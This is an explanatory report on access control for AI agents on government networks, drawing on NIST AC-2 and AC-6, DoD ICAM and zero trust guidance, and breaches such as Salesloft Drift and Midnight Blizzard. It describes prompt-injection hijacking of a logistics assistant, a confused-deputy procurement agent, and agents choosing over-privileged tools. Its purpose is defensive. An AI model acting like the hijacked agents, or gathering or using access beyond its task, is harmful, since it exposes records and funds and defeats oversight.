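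A developer might instead give every helper the same permanent account. AC-2(9) permits shared accounts only under conditions the agency has set, and NIST warns that such accounts reduce accountability. The agency could require every call to include an identifier for the helper that made it. If three administrators know the API key for the assistant's account, the agency should treat that account as shared too, and AC-2 then requires a process for changing the key when one of them leaves the group.

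An agency can also change an account's privileges while the account is in use, which NIST calls dynamic privilege management (AC-2(6)). NIST's examples include automatic changes outside normal working hours and in emergencies. The agency might switch off the assistant's ordering permission at night, when no supply officer is on duty, but leave record lookups running for mechanics on the late shift. If it suspected an attack, it could withdraw the ordering permission and investigate without cutting off the mechanics. This works only if the ordering system checks current permissions on every call. If it checks only at login, the change has no effect until the next session.

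### Recognising unusual activity

AC-2(12) requires an agency to define atypical use of an account, monitor for it and report it. CSF Tools' *AC-2(12): Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage* lists the enhancement only in the High baseline, although AC-2 requires some monitoring in every baseline. NIST's examples of atypical use are access at certain times or from locations that do not match "the normal usage patterns of individuals".

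Location is a better signal for the assistant than for the mechanic. The assistant calls from one server, so a call from any other address suggests a stolen credential. Time of day helps little if mechanics work around the clock. A normal sequence of calls is the hardest to define, because the model plans its own steps. The same question may lead to two calls one day and nine the next, and a new model version can suddenly change the pattern.

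Setting limits on what the assistant retrieves is more practical. Suppose it handles 2,000 questions a day, and the agency raises an alert whenever one question leads to requests for more than one unit's records. A hijacked assistant that requested all 40 units' records would trigger the alert. But if 1 percent of questions legitimately compare units, analysts would also get 20 false alarms a day. Allowing up to ten units per question might remove most of those false alarms, but an attacker could then take ten units' records per question without triggering an alert.

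### The replacement for form DD 2875

For decades, people who needed access to a DoD system filled in form DD 2875, the System Authorization Access Request, and passed it from one approver to the next. In December 2025 the department's Chief Information Officer (CIO) issued a memorandum moving these requests to automated workflows. DoW CIO's *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026) promises access within hours instead of weeks, and revocation as soon as a person leaves. According to Smith's *DOW Sets 2027 Deadline to Fully Retire Manual System Access Request Process* (2026), the paper process must end by September 30, 2027. Until then the two processes overlap. A security checklist dated June 17, 2026, still requires assessors to check that new requests use the latest DD 2875 where the form applies (reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Information Assurance*, 2026).

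DoD CIO's *DoD ICAM Workflow Implementation Guide* (January 2026) covered accounts for users and administrators. The August version, DoW CIO's *DoW ICAM Workflow Implementation Guide* (2026), extends lifecycle management to "non-human entities, such as applications and services". It also classifies access by non-human identities as moderate to high risk, requiring closer evaluation than routine requests.

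The procedure is still written for a human applicant. A preparer selects the user from a personnel database. The workflow retrieves the user's clearance, citizenship, training date and current post, and stops the request if an essential item is missing or out of date. It then compares the request with the target system's access rules and either approves it or sends it to a supervisor or data owner. After approval, the ICAM service instructs the target system to create the account. The service then monitors the person's status and must disable the account within 24 hours of a separation notice.

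The logistics assistant has no citizenship or training record, so applying these checks literally would stop its request before a human reviewer saw it. The guide has no substitute list for software, but a military service could write its own, requiring an entry in the agent register, a current sponsor, an authorization to operate and an approved tool list. The guide allows a workflow to create and maintain local attributes, such as sponsorship status, if each has an owner, a review schedule and a trigger for revocation. The workflow could then suspend the assistant's account if its sponsorship lapsed.

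Systems that cannot yet join the automated workflow may continue to use DD 2875 as an exception. The component's chief information security officer must endorse the exception, and the department's CIO must approve it. The exception must have an expiry or review date, a manual procedure for revoking access, and a plan for moving to the new process. An agent on such a system could get its account through DD 2875 for now.

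The DoW CIO guide also has components continuously compare the accounts they have authorized with those that exist in each system. This should help with agents, because developers can sometimes create a service account directly in a database without requesting it. But one of the guide's performance measures is the percentage of accounts "no longer associated with an active user". Unless the system links the assistant's account to its sponsor, the account could count as orphaned from the day it is created.

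### Automated provisioning and privileged access

DoD CIO's *Accelerating Adoption of Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (2024) set deadlines for automated provisioning, in which software uses central identity data to create and remove accounts. It directed components to move systems relevant to financial reporting to an approved ICAM service by the end of fiscal year 2026. Other systems were to use an approved identity provider, the service that handles logins, by the end of fiscal year 2025 and adopt automated provisioning by the end of fiscal year 2027. The aims were a clean financial audit and progress on zero trust, a security approach in which systems check each request instead of trusting those from inside the network. The memo does not mention NPEs. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the department reissued and published the memo on December 1, 2025.

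MeriTalk reports that DoD's access management policy puts DISA in charge of managing NPE access, along with the enterprise ICAM services. It also reports that Brian Hermann, DISA's cyber acquisition chief, told reporters in June 2026 that thousands of applications had modernized at different rates and had not uniformly adopted approved ICAM services. An agent that calls several of these applications may have an account created automatically in one and an account created by hand in another, and closing them takes separate steps.

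Privileged access management (PAM) software controls accounts with administrator rights by keeping their credentials in a vault and granting elevated rights for a limited time. Defense-Aerospace's *Extending ICAM into field units as the Army readies automated account provisioning* (2025) described Army plans to expand PAM and automated provisioning by the end of 2025. PAM would enforce these time limits and record administrators' changes, while automated provisioning would help eliminate orphaned accounts.

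PAM can manage service accounts, but the logistics assistant's account might not count as privileged. NIST describes privileged roles as those assigned to individuals for security-relevant functions, such as managing keys, accounts or databases. Ordering parts is not one of these functions, although a hijacked assistant could spend a lot of money doing it. An agency that wants PAM to grant the ordering permission only when needed would have to widen its definition of privileged access.

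| DoD measure | Deadline | Coverage of NPEs |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow replacing DD 2875 | September 30, 2027 | Included since August 2026, but the checks are designed for people |
| Approved ICAM service for financial reporting systems | September 30, 2026 | Not mentioned in the memo |
| Automated provisioning for other systems | September 30, 2027 | Not mentioned in the memo |
| PAM, as part of target-level zero trust | September 30, 2027 | Mainly administrators; some service accounts |

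### NPEs in the zero trust guidance

The National Security Agency (NSA) publishes guidance on carrying out DoD's zero trust framework. NSA's *User Pillar* divides the work on users into numbered activities, each with a description from the framework and a list of recommended tasks. The description of Activity 1.1.1, the user inventory, calls for an authoritative source of identities for both people and NPEs, but the tasks cover only "Users/Person Entities". An agency could therefore complete every task and still have an inventory that omits the logistics assistant. In NSA's example scenario, the organisation then disables accounts missing from the approved list unless system owners verify them. The assistant might stop working without warning, or its account might be verified and stay in use without ever being added to the inventory.

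Several later activities also cover NPEs. Under Activity 1.6.1, agencies define normal behaviour for both people and NPEs, although two of its three examples of suspicious behaviour, unusual login locations and impossible travel, fit people better than a program on one server. Activity 1.7.1 calls for removing excess permissions from application and service identities, but its tasks again refer to person entities. Under Activity 1.8.1, NPEs must authenticate at least once per session. The tasks specify multi-factor authentication with a Common Access Card or another approved method, so the agency must decide which approved method an agent can use unattended. Capability 1.9 brings the identities of people and NPEs under central management, using DoD's certificates.

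The activities closest to AC-2 are less useful for agents. NSA's advice on PAM in Activity 1.4.1 includes regular reviews of service accounts, but labels those accounts as person entities. The lifecycle process in Activity 1.5.1 consists of onboarding, job changes and offboarding. Activity 1.5.2 extends automation to as many identities as possible but adds no steps for an agent whose sponsor leaves or whose tools change. A component that manages its agents' accounts under this guidance will have to write those steps itself.

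### Shutting the assistant off

Suppose an analyst discovers that an attacker has taken control of the assistant through text planted in a maintenance record. The analyst disables the assistant's account at the identity service that issues its access tokens. The assistant can no longer obtain new tokens, but it may still hold an earlier one. Many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, without contacting the issuer, and will accept that token until it expires.

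The exposure depends on the token's lifetime. The figures below assume that the runtime renews its token only when it expires, that the shut-off comes at a random moment in the token's lifetime, and that the hijacked assistant makes 30 calls a minute.

| Token lifetime | Average exposure after shut-off | Longest exposure | Calls in the longest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 14,400 |
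| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 300 |

The time it takes to notice the attack adds to both exposures. If the analyst needed 30 minutes, the longest total exposure would be eight and a half hours with the 8-hour token and 40 minutes with the 10-minute token. Shortening the lifetime to one minute would save only nine more minutes, so faster detection would then be more valuable. With 10-minute tokens, a continuously running agent also needs 144 tokens a day instead of three, and an outage at the issuer stops it within ten minutes.

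A runtime that uses short-lived access tokens often holds a longer-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for new ones. Once the analyst disables the account, the issuer has to reject the refresh token, or the assistant can keep renewing its access.

A revocation check can close most of the remaining gap. On each call, the records system sends the token to the issuer, which replies whether it is still active, so the analyst's action takes effect at the next call. If the records system stores each reply for 60 seconds to reduce traffic, a revoked token may work for up to another minute. The issuer can instead distribute a list of revoked tokens, and the delay then depends on how often each system updates its copy. The agency also has to decide whether the records system refuses or accepts calls when the issuer fails to respond. Refusing them protects the records but stops the mechanics' lookups,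 while accepting them could let a revoked token through.

Dynamic privilege management under AC-2(6) changes privileges without waiting for users to end and restart their sessions, and NIST gives immediate revocation as an example. AC-2(13) requires agencies to disable the accounts of individuals within a set time after discovering a significant risk. NIST includes individuals "through whom adversaries will cause harm". A hijacked agent poses the same risk, but the control's wording doesn't cover it because an agent is not an individual. The agency's incident plan should therefore cover agents explicitly and authorize the analyst on duty to act without waiting for the sponsor.

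Stopping the runtime ends the assistant's own calls, but a token the attacker copied will still work from another computer, so the analyst also needs to disable the account, revoke its access and refresh tokens, and revoke its certificate. If the assistant holds a separate token for each user it is serving, revoking everything issued to the assistant is faster than finding the tokens one by one. Army officials have considered how to keep a rapid "kill switch" for accounts under the enterprise ICAM service, according to Defense-Aerospace. For an agent, the switch would also have to reach systems that maintain their own accounts and any helper agents, which can keep making calls under their own accounts after the assistant has stopped.

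## How service accounts come to hold too much access, and what it has cost

Disabling a hijacked assistant's account limits how long an attacker can use it. Until then, the account's permissions determine how much the attacker can reach, and service accounts tend to collect more permissions than they need. Most of the excess comes from small decisions that seemed reasonable at the time.

### One account for every user

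The logistics assistant uses one service account for all its users, so that account needs every permission that at least one of them has.

Suppose each of the 40 units has a mechanic and a supply officer. Both may read their unit's maintenance records, and the supply officer may also order parts for the unit. The table counts reading and ordering as separate permissions for each unit, and leaves out permission to query parts stock, which everyone has.

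| Account | Units whose records it can read | Units it can order for | Total permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Supply officer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Assistant's service account | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Someone who steals the mechanic's login can read one unit's records, but someone who steals the assistant's credential can read the records of all 40 units and order parts for any of them. When the mechanic asks about truck T-204, the assistant needs only one of its account's 80 permissions, but the other 79 remain active during the call.

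Adding a second mechanic in unit 17 gives the account no new permissions, because it can already read that unit's records. Adding a 41st unit gives it two more permissions, which it then holds while answering every question from the other 40 units. The account can also do things that none of its users can. For example, it can read the records of all 40 units, which no mechanic or supply officer can do, and together those records might show how many of the command's trucks are out of service.

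If the agency instead gave the account only the permissions that all users share, the assistant could look up parts stock and nothing else, because the mechanics of units 17 and 18 have no maintenance records in common. With a separate account for each of the 40 units, a stolen key would give access to only one unit. Separate accounts would protect less against an intruder who controls the runtime, because the runtime would hold all 40 keys.

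### How the permissions grow

An account that serves everyone needs at least the combined permissions of the people it serves, and most accounts end up with more. One reason is that a developer can grant only the permissions that the target system offers. Microsoft (2024) describes a role in its email service, full_access_as_app, that gives an application access to an organisation's mailboxes. An assistant that summarises one shared inbox needs access only to that inbox. Microsoft also lets administrators restrict an application to particular mailboxes, but they have to know about the option and set it up.

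Older systems may not offer a role limited to what the account needs. Suppose the ordering system has two roles, "viewer" and "purchaser", and a purchaser can place orders, cancel them and change delivery addresses. The assistant needs only to place orders, but its account gets all three permissions. An attacker could use the account to change a delivery address and divert parts.

Developers also grant extra permissions to get rid of errors. When a permission is missing, the system refuses a request and a user complains. A developer with a deadline can work out which of a dozen permissions is missing, or assign a broad role to clear the error. The unnecessary permissions in that role cause no symptoms, so nobody has a reason to look for them. Broad roles are more tempting for agents because the model chooses the calls. A new kind of question can lead to a refusal weeks after testing ended,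 and the developer may not want to track down the missing permission each time.

The account then gains permissions as the agent gains tools. Suppose the assistant gets a tool for reading fuel records during a three-month exercise, and the developer deletes the tool afterwards. The model can no longer request fuel records, but the account can still read them, and so can anyone who copies its key. The runtime stores the list of tools and the target system stores the permissions, often under different administrators, so changing one does not change the other.

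Agents sometimes gain permissions that nobody decided to give them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors list "unintended role inheritance" among the causes of excess access, along with misconfiguration and overly broad entitlements. An administrator might put the assistant's account in a group for logistics staff so that it can query parts stock. If the group later gets access to contractors' invoices, the assistant gets it too.

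To remove a permission, someone has to know whether the agent still needs it. The administrator of the records system can see the permission but not its purpose, and the developer who knew the purpose may have left. If removing it breaks the annual inventory, the person who removed it gets the blame, whereas leaving it in place causes no visible problem. A sponsor and a regular review can correct this if the reviewer checks each permission and not only whether the account is still in use.

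### What organisations report about their agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the results, which are the most detailed survey figures on these practices. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

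Survey respondents reported what kind of identity an agent typically uses to perform an action, and could choose several answers. Fifty-two percent chose application or workload identities, and 43 percent chose shared or generic service accounts. Thirty-six percent said agents had their own dedicated identities, 31 percent said agents operated under a human user's identity, and 12 percent were unsure.

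Baron concludes that most agents borrow an identity, but the survey counted respondents, not agents. An organisation with 50 agents on dedicated identities and one on a shared account could appear in both the 36 percent and the 43 percent. The figures do show that shared accounts are common enough for an agency to check for them before assuming that each agent has its own account.

In the survey, 74 percent of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need for their tasks (53 percent somewhat and 21 percent strongly). This is an opinion about agents in general, since the survey did not compare any account's permissions with the calls it made. People also tend to agree with survey statements. And 18 percent of respondents reported no use of agents, so some answers may reflect expectation more than experience.

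About half of the survey's respondents (52 percent) said that agents at least sometimes inherit access intended for a person or another system. When asked how an agent's access is usually determined, only 18 percent chose the agent's own permissions, while 23 percent chose the permissions of the person making the request. Baron treats the second answer as a sign of inherited access, but respondents at an agency that delegates access properly could also give it. The survey does not distinguish an agent that uses the supply officer's whole login from one whose token limits it to a single lookup.

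Setting up credentials takes time, which may encourage shortcuts. For a typical agent, 20 percent of respondents estimated four to ten days of engineering work on authentication, and 7 percent estimated more. A developer who reuses an existing account avoids most of that work and gets all of the account's permissions.

The evidence on ownership is more mixed. Only 9 percent of respondents said that nobody clearly owned the decision on how agents log in and get access. Security teams owned it in 28 percent of cases, developers in 21 percent, IT in 19 percent and identity specialists in 9 percent. Most organisations could therefore name a responsible team, but a team that sets general rules for agents may not know why one account can still read fuel records.

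Two further surveys suggest that many organisations lack a complete list of their agents. A second Cloud Security Alliance survey from January 2026, funded by the vendor Token Security, found that 82 percent of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about. It had 418 respondents. Strata (2026), an identity software vendor, published figures from more than 285 professionals, of whom 21 percent kept a real-time inventory of agents and 44 percent relied on static API keys for them. Companies with products to sell sponsored or published all three surveys, so the percentages are better used as a rough guide than as estimates for any particular sector.

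### What government auditors found

Auditors inspect real accounts, so their findings are firmer than survey answers. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inspector general audited U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), a DHS agency, from October 2024 to December 2025. The audit found that all of CBP's more than 76,000 network users had access to one highly privileged service account, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*. Any of them could use it to change passwords, alter system permissions and take over accounts that had access to sensitive data.

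At CBP, too many users could use the service account, and the account could do too much. An administrator who reviewed only an ordinary clerk's permissions would have missed the clerk's route to the service account. *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the auditors also found more than 100 paths by which users could raise their own access to administrator level. CBP's access management system did not cover all applications, and the agency could not identify every privileged account on its network.

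CBP blamed human error and difficulty tracking changes to access over time. It has since revoked the excessive privileges, and a scan found no similar misconfiguration elsewhere.

The same inspector general had earlier criticised two other parts of the department. DHS OIG (2022) found that U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) did not adequately manage and monitor access to service accounts. Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023) describes a similar failure at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The audits give more precise figures for people than for software.

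| Agency and year of report | Staff who left or moved | Service accounts |
|---|---|---|
| USCIS, 2022 | 48 of 98 leavers had access for at least 22 days afterwards | Inadequate management and monitoring |
| ICE, 2023 | 159 of 190 leavers had access after their last day | Monitoring fell short of requirements |
| CBP, 2026 | 20 percent of sampled employee accounts stayed open too long after departure; 17 percent of transferred staff kept access they no longer needed | More than 76,000 users could reach one privileged account |

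The USCIS figures come from HSToday, which also reported that DHS guidance required a new password for every service account once a year. The CNSS baselines require a change about twice as often.

The published findings on the Department of Defense are older or less specific. In 2016 its Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) noted that seven audits since fiscal year 2013 had found that components did not consistently follow access control requirements. FCW's *IG* (2016) lists unmanaged inactive accounts, missing access requests, and shared accounts without unique usernames and passwords. In a 2023 report, the DoD OIG recommended that the Air Force either disable user accounts after no more than 35 days of inactivity, put other protections in place, or formally accept the risk. The public record lists the recommendation as open. Formally accepting the risk would leave the accounts working,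 but an official would at least have decided to keep them.

Financial auditors also test who can get into the department's systems, because someone with excess access could alter a payment or an inventory figure. The DoW OIG (2026) could not give an opinion on the department's financial statements for fiscal year 2025 and identified 26 material weaknesses, which are serious gaps in financial controls. One weakness can involve a handful of accounts or thousands, so the total does not measure how common excess access is.

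None of these figures shows how many agents run on government networks or how much of their access they use. The surveys covered organisations of various sizes and locations and gave no separate result for US agencies. The audits covered people's accounts and service accounts in general. Auditors can check the accounts of departed staff against personnel records, but they have no such record for agents, and they must first find any agent that was never registered. The audits show that some agencies have struggled to control ordinary service accounts, and agents' accounts depend on the same procedures.

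### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025 a thief made large-scale use of the access held by Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets an application use another system with a token instead of a user's password.

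The intruder first got into Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service for storing source code, and had access at times between March and June 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the intruder then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts from Salesforce ran from August 8 to at least August 18, and judge that the intruder mainly wanted passwords and keys for breaking into further systems. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google's threat researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

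The intruder stole the tokens from the vendor and used them to call Salesforce directly, without misleading a language model. Better instructions to the chat agent would therefore have made no difference.

Cloudflare (2025), a network services company, reported that it used Drift to let website visitors contact it. The credential for that modest job could list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce system and read the text of its customer support cases. On August 17 the intruder exported the text in three minutes and 22 seconds, and Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no suspicious activity connected with them.

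A shorter token lifetime would have helped little, because the intruder could easily have finished the export before a ten-minute token expired. The intruder had also stolen refresh tokens, which worked until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them on August 20. A narrower permission would have helped more. A tool that passes on visitors' messages probably needs to create support cases, but it seems unlikely to need to read all the old ones.

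Cloudflare recommends that companies give outside applications the minimum access they need and restrict the network addresses they can connect from. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's system from rented cloud servers. If the credential had worked only from Drift's addresses, Salesforce would probably have refused those logins, although an intruder still inside Drift's cloud environment might have gotten around the restriction.

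Drift's email connection shows the effect of a narrower permission. The intruder also stole tokens for this connection, but they worked only for Google Workspace accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift. Larsen and colleagues report that the intruder read email from a very small number of accounts and could not have reached any others in the same organisations. The comparison is imperfect because few customers may have used the email connection.

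### The forgotten test application at Microsoft

On January 12, 2024, Microsoft detected an intrusion by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders had guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud. The account did not require a second proof of identity. From there, they found an old test application that was no longer in use but still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.

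The intruders created more applications and a new user account to approve them. Then they used the test application to grant the new applications full_access_as_app, the mailbox role described above, and read Microsoft's corporate email. The attack did not involve a language model.

The test application could give another application permission to read email, so it did not need that permission itself. According to *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*, an analysis of the published facts by the security company Wiz, the test application must have had the AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All permission, which lets an application assign permissions to others. An account with that power should count as having every permission it can assign. If the logistics assistant could edit roles in the records system, a reviewer who saw only "edit roles" in its list of permissions might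 miss that it could give itself access to every record.

Deleting the unused application or removing its power to assign permissions would have closed this route to the mailboxes. Restricting known applications to particular mailboxes would not have been enough by itself, because the intruders could create new applications and give them the wider role.

The damage extended to federal agencies because some of their staff's emails with Microsoft contained passwords or other credentials. On April 11, CISA (2024) published emergency directive *ED 24-02*, which required affected civilian agencies to reset compromised credentials, deactivate associated applications they no longer used, and check the activity logs of the users and services involved. Most of this was due by April 30. The directive did not apply to national security systems or to systems run by the Department of Defense, so it would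 not have bound the logistics assistant's owners.

In both intrusions, one credential gave access to text that contained credentials for other systems. A thief who stole the logistics assistant's credential could therefore reach more than its 80 permissions cover. If a technician has typed the password for a diagnostic laptop into a maintenance note, anyone who can read the note can also log in to the laptop. A reviewer deciding who may read free-text fields has to consider what people have typed into them.

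### An over-privileged procurement agent

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors includes an invented scenario in which an agent has too much access. An organisation deploys the agent to handle procurement approvals and communicate with vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents begin to rely on its output and trust its actions.

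An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. With carefully crafted requests, the attacker can use the agent as a confused deputy to change contracts and approve payments without setting off alerts. The logs show the agent's own identity beside each action, so the activity looks legitimate and takes longer to detect.

The scenario is plausible, but it comes with no estimate of how often such attacks happen. It also works only if the compromised tool can use everything the agent can. The logistics assistant's stock lookup is low-risk in the same sense, because it only reads. An attacker who takes over the lookup can order parts for 40 units if it runs inside the runtime and shares the assistant's key, but can see only stock levels if it runs separately with a key that only reads parts stock.

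Reviewing permissions more often would be of limited help in this scenario, because the procurement agent had too much access from its first day. A review would have to question the original grant as well as look for later additions. The agents that trusted it are a further problem. Suppose a budgeting agent releases funds whenever the logistics assistant places an order. An attacker who controls the assistant can then cause payments even though the assistant's account has no permission to make them, and a review of that account alone would not reveal the connection.

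In the guidance's second scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker compromises that component. The agent keeps relying on authorization decisions it stored at startup, so it can still call sensitive account functions that should require a check each time. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker move to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Even removing the excess permission might not stop the attacker, because the agent would keep using the stored decision.

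## Working out and enforcing the smallest set of permissions

In both of those scenarios the agent had access its work did not require. AC-6, the least privilege control in SP 800-53, prohibits this by allowing users "(or processes acting on behalf of users)" only the access they need for the tasks the organisation has assigned.

### What AC-6 requires

The phrase about processes means that AC-6 covers software. When the assistant looks up truck T-204 for the mechanic, it is a process acting on behalf of a user. When it checks parts stock overnight, it has no user, but NIST's discussion of AC-6 also applies least privilege to system processes.

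The wording leaves open which task counts. If the task is to answer logistics questions for 40 units, all 80 permissions on the assistant's account are necessary and the agency complies, but only one is necessary if the task is to answer the mechanic's question. The words "on behalf of users" favour the narrower reading, but AC-6 does not require an agency to recalculate permissions for each request, so an assessor could accept either. NIST expects agencies to consider creating additional processes, roles and accounts where least privilege needs them, so an agency cannot excuse a broad account just because the ordering system has only one suitable role.

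Seven of the ten enhancements bear most directly on the assistant. The last column gives the default selection in NIST's SP 800-53B.

| AC-6 enhancement | Application to the assistant | NIST baselines |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Only specified people or roles may use security functions | It cannot create accounts, edit access lists or change what the logs record | Moderate, High |
| (2) Ordinary accounts for non-security work | An administrator asking about a truck does so from an ordinary account | Moderate, High |
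| (4) Separate processing domains | The software that reads maintenance text runs apart from the software that places orders | None |
| (5) Privileged accounts only for specified personnel or roles | It gets no administrator account | Moderate, High |
| (7) Periodic review of privileges | A reviewer checks whether it still needs each of its 80 permissions | Moderate, High |
| (9) Logging of privileged functions | The log records every change to its tools or rules | Moderate, High |
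| (10) No privileged functions for non-privileged users | Other systems refuse if it tries to switch off a security check | Moderate, High |

AC-6 is in the Moderate and High baselines but not the Low one. A low-impact civilian system must enforce whatever permissions the agency grants, but by default those permissions don't have to be minimal.

Enhancement (1) matters more for agents than its wording suggests. NIST counts access control lists and filtering rules as security-relevant information, and the rules that limit an agent's tool calls are much the same. If one of the assistant's tools could edit files on the assistant's server, a planted instruction might lead the model to rewrite those rules. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, from the federal programme that authorizes commercial cloud services, applies the enhancement to all functions not publicly accessible and all security-relevant information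 not publicly available.

The other enhancements have gaps the agency must fill. Under (7), the agency chooses which classes of users to review and how often, so it could leave out service accounts. The logging in (9) covers administrative functions such as creating accounts, but not parts orders unless the agency adds them.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

AC-6 is easiest to apply when someone can list a task's steps before it starts, and nobody can do that for the logistics assistant. NIST has not yet issued guidance that settles the question Booth and colleagues asked the public about such agents.

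*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the problem into five levels: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the arguments of the call, the amount of data returned, and the authority passed to a sub-agent. An agency can get one level right and another wrong. For example, a mechanic may need permission to look up a date in a truck's records, but the records system returns too much data if it sends the whole file.

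A task may also have more than one smallest set of permissions. Suppose the date of the pump replacement appears both in unit 17's maintenance records and in its log of issued parts. Permission to read either one is enough, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that the smallest set was not unique for 29.8 to 33.3 percent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and for 3.2 percent of tasks on Google's. Someone then has to decide which permission would do less damage if misused.

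### Measuring the excess

To compare ways of limiting an agent, an agency can calculate the excess, meaning the share of granted permissions that a task never needs:

```
excess = (permissions granted - permissions needed) / permissions granted
```

The formula assumes that the grant includes everything the task needs. The table compares the assistant's fixed role, which has 80 permissions, with a grant that lasts for one task and covers whatever the user is allowed to do in unit 17.

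| Task | Permissions needed | Excess, fixed role | Permissions in per-task grant | Excess, per-task grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic looks up T-204 | 1 | 98.75% | 1 | 0% |
| Supply officer looks up T-204 | 1 | 98.75% | 2 | 50% |
| Supply officer reads the record and orders a pump | 2 | 97.5% | 2 | 0% |

The grant for the supply officer's lookup has 50 percent excess because it is based on the officer's permissions rather than on what the request needs. A read-only grant would reduce the excess to zero.

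A simple count of permissions gives reading a record the same weight as spending money. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) weights unnecessary calls by the harm they could do. A reversible read or draft that affects only the user has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that involves money or a third party has a weight of 27. The excess permissions for the mechanic's question are 39 read permissions, with a total weight of 39, and 40 order permissions, with a total weight of 1,080. Switching off ordering during lookups would remove about half of these permissions but 96.5 percent of their total weight. The weights are a matter of judgment, and a commander worried about an enemy learning how many trucks were out of service would give reading a higher weight.

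Sharma and colleagues also report the share of required calls that a system lets through, because a system that refused every call would score perfectly on excess but leave the agent unable to do its job.

### Fixing a role at design time

The developer of a fixed role starts from a list of the agent's tools and the jobs it has to do. The developer finds out which permission the target system requires for each tool, then grants the account all of those permissions. The list of permissions stays the same until someone edits it. An assessor can read the list, and the target system enforces it as it would for any other account.

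The list has to cover every proper request from every user, which produces the 98.75 percent excess above. Developers may also request permissions that none of the agent's tools can use. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services. It compared the operations allowed by each connector's requested permissions with those allowed by the smallest set its tools needed. Six connectors requested broader permissions than their tools needed.

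| Connector | Operations allowed | Operations under the smallest sufficient permissions | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 | 36% |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 58% |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 | 59% |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 43% |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 | 40% |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 | 9% |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only the ability to read email, but its permissions also allowed changing and deleting it. The vendors may have corrected these settings since 2025. The percentages compare each connector's permissions with what all of its tools need together, so the excess for a single task would usually be higher.

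A fixed role is still useful as an upper limit on narrower grants. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes combining an upper limit for each role, a classifier that assesses the current task, and a list of permissions that an agent may not hold at the same time.

### Trimming from usage logs

A reviewer can compare an account's permissions with the calls it made over a period such as 90 days, ask the sponsor about the unused ones, and remove those that nobody can justify. Suppose the logs show that the assistant read the records of all 40 units but ordered parts for only 28. Removing the other 12 order permissions leaves 68, and the excess for the mechanic's question falls from 98.75 to 98.5 percent. Trimming works well for permissions that are no longer needed, such as access to fuel records after an exercise, but the account must keep every permission that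 any of its users needs. Trimming can also remove a permission needed for the annual inventory, because 90 days of logs may not include the inventory.

Logs record what an agent used, which may be more than it needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 percent of cases when a lower-privilege one would have been enough. A reviewer who set permissions from their logs would keep the broader ones. Calls that result from a prompt injection also look like ordinary use in the logs.

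Removing a permission and repeating the task gives better evidence. *Aletheia* (2026) describes such a test for coding agents. The agent does a programming task with every permission it has requested, then repeats it under the same instructions with one permission removed. If the second program still passes its tests, the permission was unnecessary, even if the agent had to change its plan after a refusal.

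An agency could try this with the logistics assistant on a copy of its systems, using invented orders. The agency should repeat each run, since the model may take different steps the next time, and test removing permissions in combination. If the maintenance records and the issued-parts log both contain the pump's date, permission to read either one looks unnecessary while the assistant can still read the other, but removing both permissions would break the lookup.

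### Granting permissions for one task

With per-task grants, the assistant starts with no permissions. When the mechanic asks a question, software works out which permissions the answer requires, checks them against the upper limit for the role, and issues a credential that covers only those. The software withdraws the credential when the task ends.

MiniScope uses ordinary software, rather than a model's judgment, to work out which permissions an agent needs. The agent's model submits a plan listing its expected calls. The software then looks for the least sensitive set of permissions that covers every call in the plan, treating a permission as more sensitive if it allows more tools. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each permission is either in the set or out of it. The user approves any permission not already granted, and MiniScope blocks calls outside the approved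 set. In tests, it added 1 to 6 percent to the agent's running time.

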